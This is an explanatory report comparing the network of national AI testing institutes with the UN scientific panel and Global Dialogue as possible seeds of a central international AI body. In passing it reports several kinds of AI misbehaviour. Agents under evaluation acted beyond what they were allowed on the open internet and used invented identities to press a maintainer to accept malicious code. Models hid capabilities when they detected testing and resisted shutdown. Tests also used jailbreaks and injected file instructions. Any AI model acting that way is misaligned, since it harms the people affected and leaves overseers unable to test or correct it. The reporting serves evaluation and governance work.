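# Which existing forum could grow into a central international AI body

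## What a central AI body would do and how to judge a candidate

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China, but the models affect people everywhere. Governments discuss AI in many forums. Their testing offices cooperate in a network, the United Nations has a scientific panel, and the OECD (a club of mostly wealthy economies) runs a partnership on AI. Heads of government have met at AI summits since 2023, and the G20 group of large economies has taken up the subject. In Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries agreed to found an organisation for AI cooperation. None of these forums has authority over frontier AI. As of December 2026, there was no central body, meaning one international organisation with lead responsibility for governing frontier AI.

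By then politicians were asking for something like a central AI body. In September the leaders of more than twenty governments urged UN members to explore creating an institution for frontier AI, in a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in Barbados that states should agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, and should put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

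The Paris Call of 9 November illustrates the situation these appeals were meant to fix. Its first signatories were six national leaders, ten companies and four civil-society groups. They credited five earlier efforts, including a G7 process, a set of company commitments from a summit in Seoul and a Security Council meeting, and then promised a further common framework (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The French group CeSIA replied that the new call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

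Scholars disagree about whether AI governance needs a central body. If states do want one, they will probably build on an existing forum. Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies in *International AI Institutions*, but cautioned that states now tend to expand the institutions they already have. Which forum could take on the role depends first on what the central body would have to do.

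### The tasks

Two surveys from 2023 supply most of the vocabulary. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions. Four concern research and access: supporting safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI jointly, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. Maas and Villalobos sort 49 proposals into seven institutional models, which include many of the same functions and add emergency response. Together, the surveys yield six tasks that a central body might plausibly take on.

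Scientific assessment means establishing what experts know about AI's capabilities and risks, so that governments argue from the same facts. The standard example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on some 14,000 papers. Government representatives review the key documents line by line with the scientists, and any change they propose must fit the underlying science. An AI panel would have less research to draw on. Ho and colleagues noted how little existed on the risks of advanced AI, and they doubted that a panel chosen for broad political representation would easily reach a scientific consensus.

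The second task is setting standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for aviation. Its safety standards matter because states can close their airspace to flights from countries that fall short of them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which an international organisation would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. After a lead time, a country would have to write these penalties into its own law to keep its certificate. International enforcement usually fails because each state would rather leave it to the others, but under this scheme a state that stopped enforcing would lose its own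 market access.

Testing and verification often go together, but testing shows what a model can do, while verification shows whether a developer or a state has kept a promise. Almost everyone who discusses verification cites the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. Less intrusive arrangements include the Paris climate agreement, under which states report on themselves, and the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering and examines whether countries have adopted good rules. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. They also noted that training an advanced model takes so much computing power that large efforts are difficult to hide, which would help inspectors. Maas and Villalobos cite critics of the nuclear analogy who argue that nobody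 can safeguard an AI system the way inspectors safeguard uranium. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act, and does not punish them itself.

Incident reporting requires participants to tell each other when something goes wrong. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, concluded a few months after Chernobyl, requires governments to give notice of any accident that could send radiation across their borders. An AI version could cover near misses as well as accidents, and Guterres asked for openness about both.

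Emergency convening is the power to call governments together quickly. The head of the World Health Organization can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing a committee of experts, and then issue recommendations to all member states. The September signatories wanted an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which would let governments meet before anyone is hurt. Meeting that early would address Maas and Villalobos's concern that countermeasures might come too late once a dangerous system is already in use.

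The earlier literature contains little on these last two tasks. Ho and colleagues include neither among their eight functions, and Maas and Villalobos found few proposals for emergency response. By late 2026 heads of government were asking for both.

Sharing benefits is the sixth task, and for many poorer countries it may be the main reason to join. The IAEA keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium that member states can draw on if their normal supply fails, which gives them less reason to enrich their own. Ho and colleagues suggested that access to safe AI could likewise reward states that accept common rules. But they cautioned that a general-purpose model powerful enough to be worth having is also powerful enough to misuse. Computing power is easier to share, and Xinhua reported that participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips.

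The 2023 lists included joint development of frontier AI and control of its inputs, but the September signatories asked for neither. They wanted a new institution to handle standards, verification and convening. A forum that could never do those three things is a poor candidate, however well it performs other functions.

### How a forum could become the nucleus

A nucleus is an existing forum whose members, staff, mandate or legal form would be the starting point for the central body. A forum could serve as a nucleus in four ways, which have very different requirements.

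States could give the forum new powers, as they slowly did with the IAEA. They founded it in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, made it central to nuclear non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968, and strengthened its inspections in 1997. Similarly, the GATT, a looser agreement on tariffs, gradually became the World Trade Organization. The IAEA's growth took forty years, which is a long time in AI. In 2023, Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit, but states have not founded it.

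States could also use the forum to host a new body, which would have its own task and experts but borrow the forum's legal standing and premises. The proposals that Maas and Villalobos collected include an AI safety unit inside the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets technical standards, and a committee on AI governance attached to the G20. Hosting is quicker than building an organisation from nothing, but the new body usually inherits the host's members and voting rules.

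A merger would combine forums that each have part of what is needed. Ho and colleagues thought a scientific commission and a joint safety research project were an obvious pair, since summarising research and doing it require much the same expertise. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI set a precedent when they merged their AI work in 2024.

Finally, a forum could lend its staff and methods to a central body that states set up elsewhere. The lenders would mostly be AI safety institutes, government offices that test advanced AI models and research their risks, though several have dropped "safety" from their names. An institute typically employs technical specialists, negotiates with companies for access to their models and tests, for instance, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Most institutes have no power to forbid a release, but they can share their know-how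 fairly easily. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers agreed to explore sharing the British institute's testing and evaluation practices with its Norwegian counterpart. The Paris signatories saw a similar role for the institutes' international network, which could make test methods and results comparable between countries.

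Lending is the least demanding of the four because the lender's mandate hardly has to change, but someone else has to supply the authority.

### Four tests

The simplest test to apply is membership, meaning which states belong to the forum and, above all, which are missing. Ho and colleagues thought it important that rules reach every country, particularly those with frontier AI companies. A small group decides faster but may struggle to recruit other states later, when the rules are already written. A large group can end up with whatever its least willing member will accept. Trager and colleagues would start small if necessary and expand, partly because a working small group gives other states a reason to reach agreement. A forum's record of admitting new members therefore matters as well as its current size.

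Technical capacity is the staff, computing power, security clearances and model access that a body needs to test frontier AI independently of its developers. Budgets and headcounts are the obvious evidence of capacity, but model access is often harder to get than money. According to Ho and colleagues, researchers can develop many tests through a developer's online interface, but studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who holds the weights can copy the model, so companies and their governments will ask who else belongs to the forum before granting any access. Trager and colleagues warned that some states might use a monitoring body to gain access to the laboratories' technology.

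Legitimacy is the acceptance by states and publics that a body has the right to act. It can come from who takes part or from how well the body performs. Performance takes years to show, so young forums are better judged by who appoints their experts and officials, and who votes. Trager and colleagues would put technical and civil-society representatives on the board alongside states with and without frontier companies. But a seat may bring little influence. Maas and Villalobos cite a criticism of AI initiatives that invite participants from the Global South without giving them the resources to take part properly, and a few delegations can do all the drafting even in a forum with many member countries.

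Voting rules matter for the same reason. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member formally objects, so every member has a veto. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can decide by majority. On 25 November 2026, one of its committees voted on a draft about AI governance that the United States and the European Union had objected to. It passed with 79 states in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. Under a consensus rule, any one of the 57 could have stopped it. But a majority vote can pass a text without making the states that opposed it cooperate. In this case, the 79 supporters were well under half of the membership, and the opponents included or represented much of the world's AI industry.

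The fourth test is room to expand the mandate, meaning what the forum's founding document allows it to do and how hard that is to change. What counts as evidence is the legal step required and who can block it. Three kinds of forum come up again and again:

- An informal group such as the G7 or G20 has no founding treaty. Its leaders can take up a new subject at their next meeting, but their declarations do not bind anyone in law. The British-Norwegian statement, too, includes a line that it creates no rights or obligations.
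- A body under the General Assembly rests on a resolution, which is a formal decision of the Assembly. Resolutions can create UN bodies and give them tasks. In August 2025 the Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. To states outside the UN's own machinery of budgets and committees, though, a resolution is generally a recommendation.
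- A treaty-based organisation, such as the World Health Organization, exists because states signed and ratified a founding agreement, often after a vote in parliament. It can carry binding duties and a permanent staff. To enlarge its powers substantially, members may have to amend the treaty or write a new one, and then ratify that.

The forums whose mandates are easiest to widen are mostly the ones that gain least from a wider mandate. A high score on this test means little until we know what the new mandate would let the body do.

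### Acceptability to Washington and Beijing

A forum could do well on all four tests and still fail because the United States or China rejects it. Acceptability is therefore a separate condition, met if both countries would join the body or at least not obstruct it. Current membership is a poor guide to acceptability, since a government may be content to belong to a forum precisely because the forum has no power.

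The signs in late 2026 were mixed at best. Neither country joined the September call (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). That same month, President Trump convened leading technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

How much a body needs the United States and China to accept it depends on its task. A scientific panel can publish its findings over the objections of either government, and a benefit-sharing fund could probably work without one of them. Verification would need both to accept it, because many of the data centres that inspectors would most need to enter are in those two countries.

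## The network of national AI safety institutes

Verifying anything about frontier AI requires people who know how to test models, and several governments already employ such people in their AI safety institutes. Ten institutes and similar offices cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The Network is an obvious candidate to grow into a central body because it brings together testers, while most other AI forums bring together diplomats, ministers or appointed experts. However, nearly all the technical capacity belongs to individual members, who have given the Network itself very few resources.

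### From Seoul to San Diego

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) also lists possible next steps, such as exchanging tests, sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not join the network. In September 2024, two American cabinet secretaries announced that Kenya would be the final member instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* by the think tank CSIS.

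The founders, who met in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two years later the Network still had the same ten members. China is the most important absentee because it is the only country besides the United States with several frontier developers. India has its own institute, and Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*), but neither country is a member. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs.

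The United States became the Network's chair. According to the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, the members agreed on four priorities: safety research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information more widely. They left governance and structure for discussion at the meeting. They also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but this money came from individual governments and charities for their own programmes and gave the Network no budget. South Korea promised the most, $7.2 million over four years.

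After a summit in Paris in February 2025, who should chair the Network remained undecided until July, according to slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute. The directors met in Vancouver that month, and the Australian Department of Industry lists representatives of every member except Kenya.

In San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed on a new name, a narrower purpose and a new leader. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that Britain became Network Coordinator and that the group would "re-focus" on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the word dropped from the name. The founders had wanted a shared understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them, and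 the Seoul signatories had mentioned monitoring incidents. The Network's later descriptions of its purpose include neither aim and focus on how to measure what a model can do.

The narrower purpose may have helped keep the United States in the Network. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission that, as Wählisch describes it, puts more weight on national security and competitiveness. A network devoted to measurement fits that mission better than one devoted to safety. The United States had not left by February 2026, when the agency published the Network's findings on its website, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

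### The joint tests

The members' main joint work has been three testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no fourth exercise in the Network's publications.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Members that ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |
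| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Anonymised, both open and closed |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
| Subject | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests; hacking | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents |

The November 2024 pilot produced the most useful result for verification, although its subject was trivial. Teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on the same model, each using its own software, and met weekly to compare notes. On a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, so their results should have agreed. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out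 of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After they corrected for this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team spent time refining its instructions and let the model reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions and no examples. If states had agreed to inspect any model that scored above 80 on some dangerous skill, testers using these methods could all have acted honestly, yet only the Americans would have called for an inspection.

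By February 2025 the members had learned to settle such choices beforehand, which saved time. To test whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English, they translated about 6,000 prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are inputs designed to bypass safeguards. Singapore ran all the tests, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese ones on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. A third model graded the answers, and native speakers checked its grades.

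Safeguards in the other languages were somewhat weaker than in English, generally within 10 to 15 per cent, and were weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Cantonese and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that most results rest on a single run, few people checked the grading, and literal translation often missed the cultural context. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes a separate strand in which the British team tested Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, one supplied by France. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks, and the Americans helped only with input and analysis.

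The United States took no part in the July 2025 exercise, although its representative attended that month's meeting in Vancouver. Singapore and Britain published the findings for that meeting. This time the exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to complete a task. Singapore's team gave two models simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some requests were openly harmful. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were careless, such as an order to send information to someone who shared a name with another contact. France contributed tasks from an existing collection, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on phishing, impersonation and other fraud (Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

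The agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tasks. In the previous exercise, where models only answered questions, the best results were around 99 per cent. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but the drop is big enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, mostly by being too lenient.

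For the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office started with identical settings, then each varied a few, such as the randomness of the model's output or the number of attempts it got. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce brought almost no extra successes. The testers rightly cautioned that this might not hold for better models. A year later the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If so, members with small budgets may now be unable to repeat the tests that matter most.

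The stated aim of all three exercises was to improve methods, and they succeeded. But anyone could already download every model named in the reports, so the members have not shown in these exercises that they can jointly examine a company's unreleased model and agree on whether it is dangerous.

### What the members have agreed on

In February 2026 the Network listed eight areas of consensus, which are sensible and probably uncontroversial among testers. It said testers should decide beforehand what they want to measure, document their choices so that others can repeat the work, check transcripts for errors, state their uncertainty, report each evaluation separately and put the main findings in plain language. They should also fit their settings to the purpose of the test and consider other languages and cultures.

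The open questions in the same document, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, show more clearly how far the science still has to go. Members and companies had not agreed on whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability leads to harm, what testers with limited resources should do first, or how uniform their reports should be. It was also unclear how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, and how much to publish when a detailed method might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

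The Network's first guidance document came out in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is a manual for running automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. In its process, testers first define the ability they want to measure, look for an existing test of it, and check that the test is hard enough to separate good models from each other and unlikely to have been in their training data. They then write the instructions to the model, compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones, and search for bugs. The manual covers at length how to get a model's best performance, because a badly prompted model looks safer than it is.

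The document is useful to its intended readers, outside testers working for businesses and governments, but it would be less useful to a central body. It leaves out how to build new tests and how to interpret the results, although common interpretation had been one of the founding priorities. It also excludes agents, deliberate attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and experiments on whether a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do, which together cover most of what inspectors of a dangerous model would want to know.

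The members have begun to fill the gaps. They plan to address agents next, and several institutes have published papers on the open questions, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The French institute advises testers with little money to ask first which decision their results will affect. The Canadian institute argues for openness in general but would withhold details such as biological, chemical or hacking data.

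Such guidance could also influence regulation without the Network having any authority. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the guidance itself notes. A regulator that needs to define "reproducible" could adopt a method that ten members have accepted.

### Whose capacity it is

The Network has no laboratory of its own, so it tests models using its members' staff, computers and software. How capable the Network seems therefore depends on which member one looks at.

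The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) has the best-documented capacity in the network. It reports £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Leading companies let it examine their models before release.

Resources on that scale matter because tests become too easy as models improve. In early December 2026, OpenAI models passed a test that the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, in *AI safety*, listed as the hardest British cybersecurity test. The Network's pilot used public tests that the members thought were probably too easy to tell strong models apart.

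Despite its resources, the British institute cannot give companies orders. As Wählisch points out, it has no power to insist on further tests, demand better safeguards or delay a release, and it sees models because the companies allow it to. It might lose that access if it criticised them harshly. Strong testers also create risks. In July 2026, agents the institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the open internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, using invented identities to press the person in charge to approve it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. To its credit, it discovered and disclosed the incident itself, but any central body that tests frontier AI will need better containment.

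The American institute has had remarkable access on a much smaller budget. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed agreements, while OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, from the grants website Granted AI, puts the institute's operating budget for fiscal 2026 at $10 million. The think tank IFP estimated that everything the government had asked of the institute would cost up to $84 million, roughly what Britain spends.

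Then the White House moved much of the work elsewhere. On 2 June 2026 the president ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring AI's hacking abilities. Developers could volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. The order gave CAISI no role, and officials had already told the centre to take down its announcement of the new agreements, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). In a letter released later that month, Senator Budd cited reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings, and asked the White House to let it continue (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

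By August the NSA had a key role in the voluntary programme and wanted access to every model, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) described CAISI as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. It had not shut down, and in October Scale AI had released a test of chemistry risks in partnership with the centre (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, FedScoop, 2026). But it is no longer clear that CAISI, the Network's American member, does the most important American testing, and the NSA, as an intelligence agency, has good reasons not to share its findings with nine foreign partners.

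Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published exercises to see what each participant had done. Kenya started by reviewing Kiswahili answers and moved on to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model itself. Singapore's team ran the Kenyan tasks using Singapore's scoring rules. Money alone doesn't explain this, because Canada is wealthy and has no documented model runs either. It is unclear from the records whether either country wanted a larger role. Still, the automatic grading of agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no seat in the network, and Kenya, which could spot the Kiswahili errors, had no control over the grading.

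A government that joins the Network gets shared methods and a chance to contribute, but not Britain's access to AI models, because companies grant access to one institute at a time. That access would be the main attraction for most potential members.

### Room to expand

The Network's public documents include a statement of intent and a mission statement by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), but no charter. They describe no secretariat, common budget or voting rule. Britain coordinates the Network and describes this role as one for 2026. Most meetings have taken place around academic conferences or AI summits. This suits researchers well enough, but nobody is responsible for convening the members when a model turns out to be dangerous.

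This informality makes the Network easy to change. The members altered its name, purpose and leadership at one meeting, without having to amend a treaty or consult a parliament. In principle they could widen its purpose just as fast, for instance by agreeing to report incidents to each other or to pay for a small secretariat in London. However, the only big change so far made the purpose narrower. The Network also has no voting rule, so no member can veto a project, but any member can stay away from one it dislikes, as the Americans did in July 2025.

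Any authority over members would have to come from the ten governments, because the institutes are technical offices whose directors cannot commit a state to accept inspections. Ministers could sign a non-binding memorandum that creates a secretariat and sets out how to admit new members. Binding duties, such as letting another member's testers examine a domestic company's model, would require a treaty or new national laws. Either would need far more political support than the Network has sought, particularly in Washington.

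Lending methods and trained people is the only way the Network could soon become the nucleus of a central body. The Network has no legal form that could host another body and no powers that states could gradually enlarge. Its members do have methods and trained people, and a central body would need both from its first day.

### Could shared methods lead to verification?

The hopeful case for the Network is that governments are using it to work out common testing methods. Any agreement that depends on what a model can do needs these first. In the pilot, three competent teams with no reason to mislead each other got different scores when they tested the same model on school maths. Rival governments would treat a gap like that as evidence of fraud. In only three months, the members went from debugging each other's code to planning their tests together. They could next develop common tests for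 agents, which a future inspectorate could adopt.

Sceptics can reply that testing methods were never the main obstacle, because a company that can refuse a test or withhold its strongest model is not seriously under inspection. Wählisch adds that companies can cite government testing in their reports without revealing what the testers found. Testing is also becoming more secret where it is most advanced. Under the American order, the director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments even with developers and researchers, so a foreign institute can hardly expect more access.

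Voluntary access is the easier of these problems to solve. Any member could pass a law requiring companies to submit models for testing, without any change to the Network. Secrecy is harder, because a government has the most reason to hide a result when the capability is most dangerous, which is also when other countries most need to know. As a partial solution, each institute could test models at home using an agreed method and tell the others only whether a model exceeded a set threshold. Close allies might accept that, but a rival would want to repeat the test, which would require the model, enough computing power and its own staff. Few of the ten members have all of these, and the Chinese government, whose trust would matter most, has no part in developing the methods.

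The network would show convincing progress if two members separately tested the same unreleased model and published a joint verdict. Britain and the United States both have the necessary access, but in late 2026 the American centre was not publishing even its own verdicts.

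## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Network brings together people who can test AI models, but it has only ten members, and China is not among them. By contrast, all 193 member states of the United Nations can take part in its AI work, which rests on two forums that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess research on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI. Neither forum tests models or makes rules, so their potential to grow into a central body depends on what states could add to them.

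### From an advisory report to a resolution

The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres appointed in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended both a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The advisers also wanted a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to link the UN's scattered work on AI. They discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one. They wrote that states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

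That same month, states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology. In it they promised to create the panel and the dialogue, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) recounts, but not an agency. The UN now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which does part of the job the advisers had in mind, though AI is only one of its subjects.

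Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details, which lasted until August 2025 and left the text less ambitious. Their June draft anticipated a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and their July draft anticipated a negotiated declaration. Under the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

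The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August. The United States let it through, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. Less than six months later, the United States began to object.

### How the UN Panel works

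The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out who can sit on the Panel. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 names to the General Assembly, which appoints the members for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The first call attracted more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026).

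The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and have pledged not to take instructions from any government. One co-chair must be from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected as co-chairs Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment linked to the AI summits.

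The Panel must deliver one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year, and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. For example, its members may tell governments that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI, but they may not tell them to stop building it. They work from existing research and have no mandate to run experiments. Military AI is also outside their mandate. This complicates the study of frontier AI, because a model that can find holes in software is equally useful to criminals, defenders and armies.

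Governments have less control over the Panel's report than over the IPCC's key documents, which they review line by line. The Panel's co-chairs must hear the General Assembly's views up to twice a year, but no government can edit the report. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that people who had seen the wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised this separation, according to a United Nations transcript. The arrangement makes the Panel faster and harder to censor. But because no government has endorsed the findings, a government that dislikes them can dismiss them more easily than a summary its own delegates approved.

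### Money, staff and access to models

The General Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support both forums "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make public donations. The donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat acknowledges in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors, but it gives no amounts.

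The same report names the secretariat's staff. Under the coordinator, UN Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, three people work on coordination and support, two on fundraising and logistics, three on communications, and three on editing and drafting. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, such as its telecommunications agency and its human rights office. By comparison, the British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The Panel's expertise lies mainly with its members, several of whom are leading AI researchers, but the resolution gives them no laboratory or computing power.

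It also does not oblige anyone to show the Panel's members a model or unpublished data. The Panel may consult outside experts informally, so a company could volunteer information. But the members observed that even government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Their account of how Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws cites Anthropic's publications and an article from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. If those sources had left out something important, the Panel would have had no right to demand it.

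### The appointment vote

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States had asked for the vote, and only Paraguay joined it in opposing the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

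She objected to the UN having such a role at all, so better reports from the Panel are unlikely to overcome her objection. Two Americans nevertheless serve on the Panel, since members do not represent their governments.

Tunisia and Ukraine also abstained, Ukraine because of one member. Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly votes on the list as a whole, a state that objects to one expert has to accept that person or withhold its support from the other 39.

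The margin was less overwhelming than it looks because 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. But support from 117 governments is still a strong claim to legitimacy, and the supporters included many developing countries that have no seat in the Network. They expect something in return. China's representative wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran's asked it to listen to developing countries. Britain's representative, more concerned with procedure, urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

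### The preliminary report

The Panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the appointment vote. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. She called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree will not drift towards the most alarming claim.

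The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached the fairly alarming conclusion that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, partly because safety tests are becoming less reliable. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Some models can detect when they are being tested and could hide a dangerous skill. In laboratory experiments, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Agents are even harder to assess because they act for long periods with little supervision, and several agents together may behave in ways that a test of one would miss. The Panel concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them is growing.

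They were more cautious about biological weapons. They accepted that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop dangerous organisms, but listed the size of the risk among the questions science cannot yet answer.

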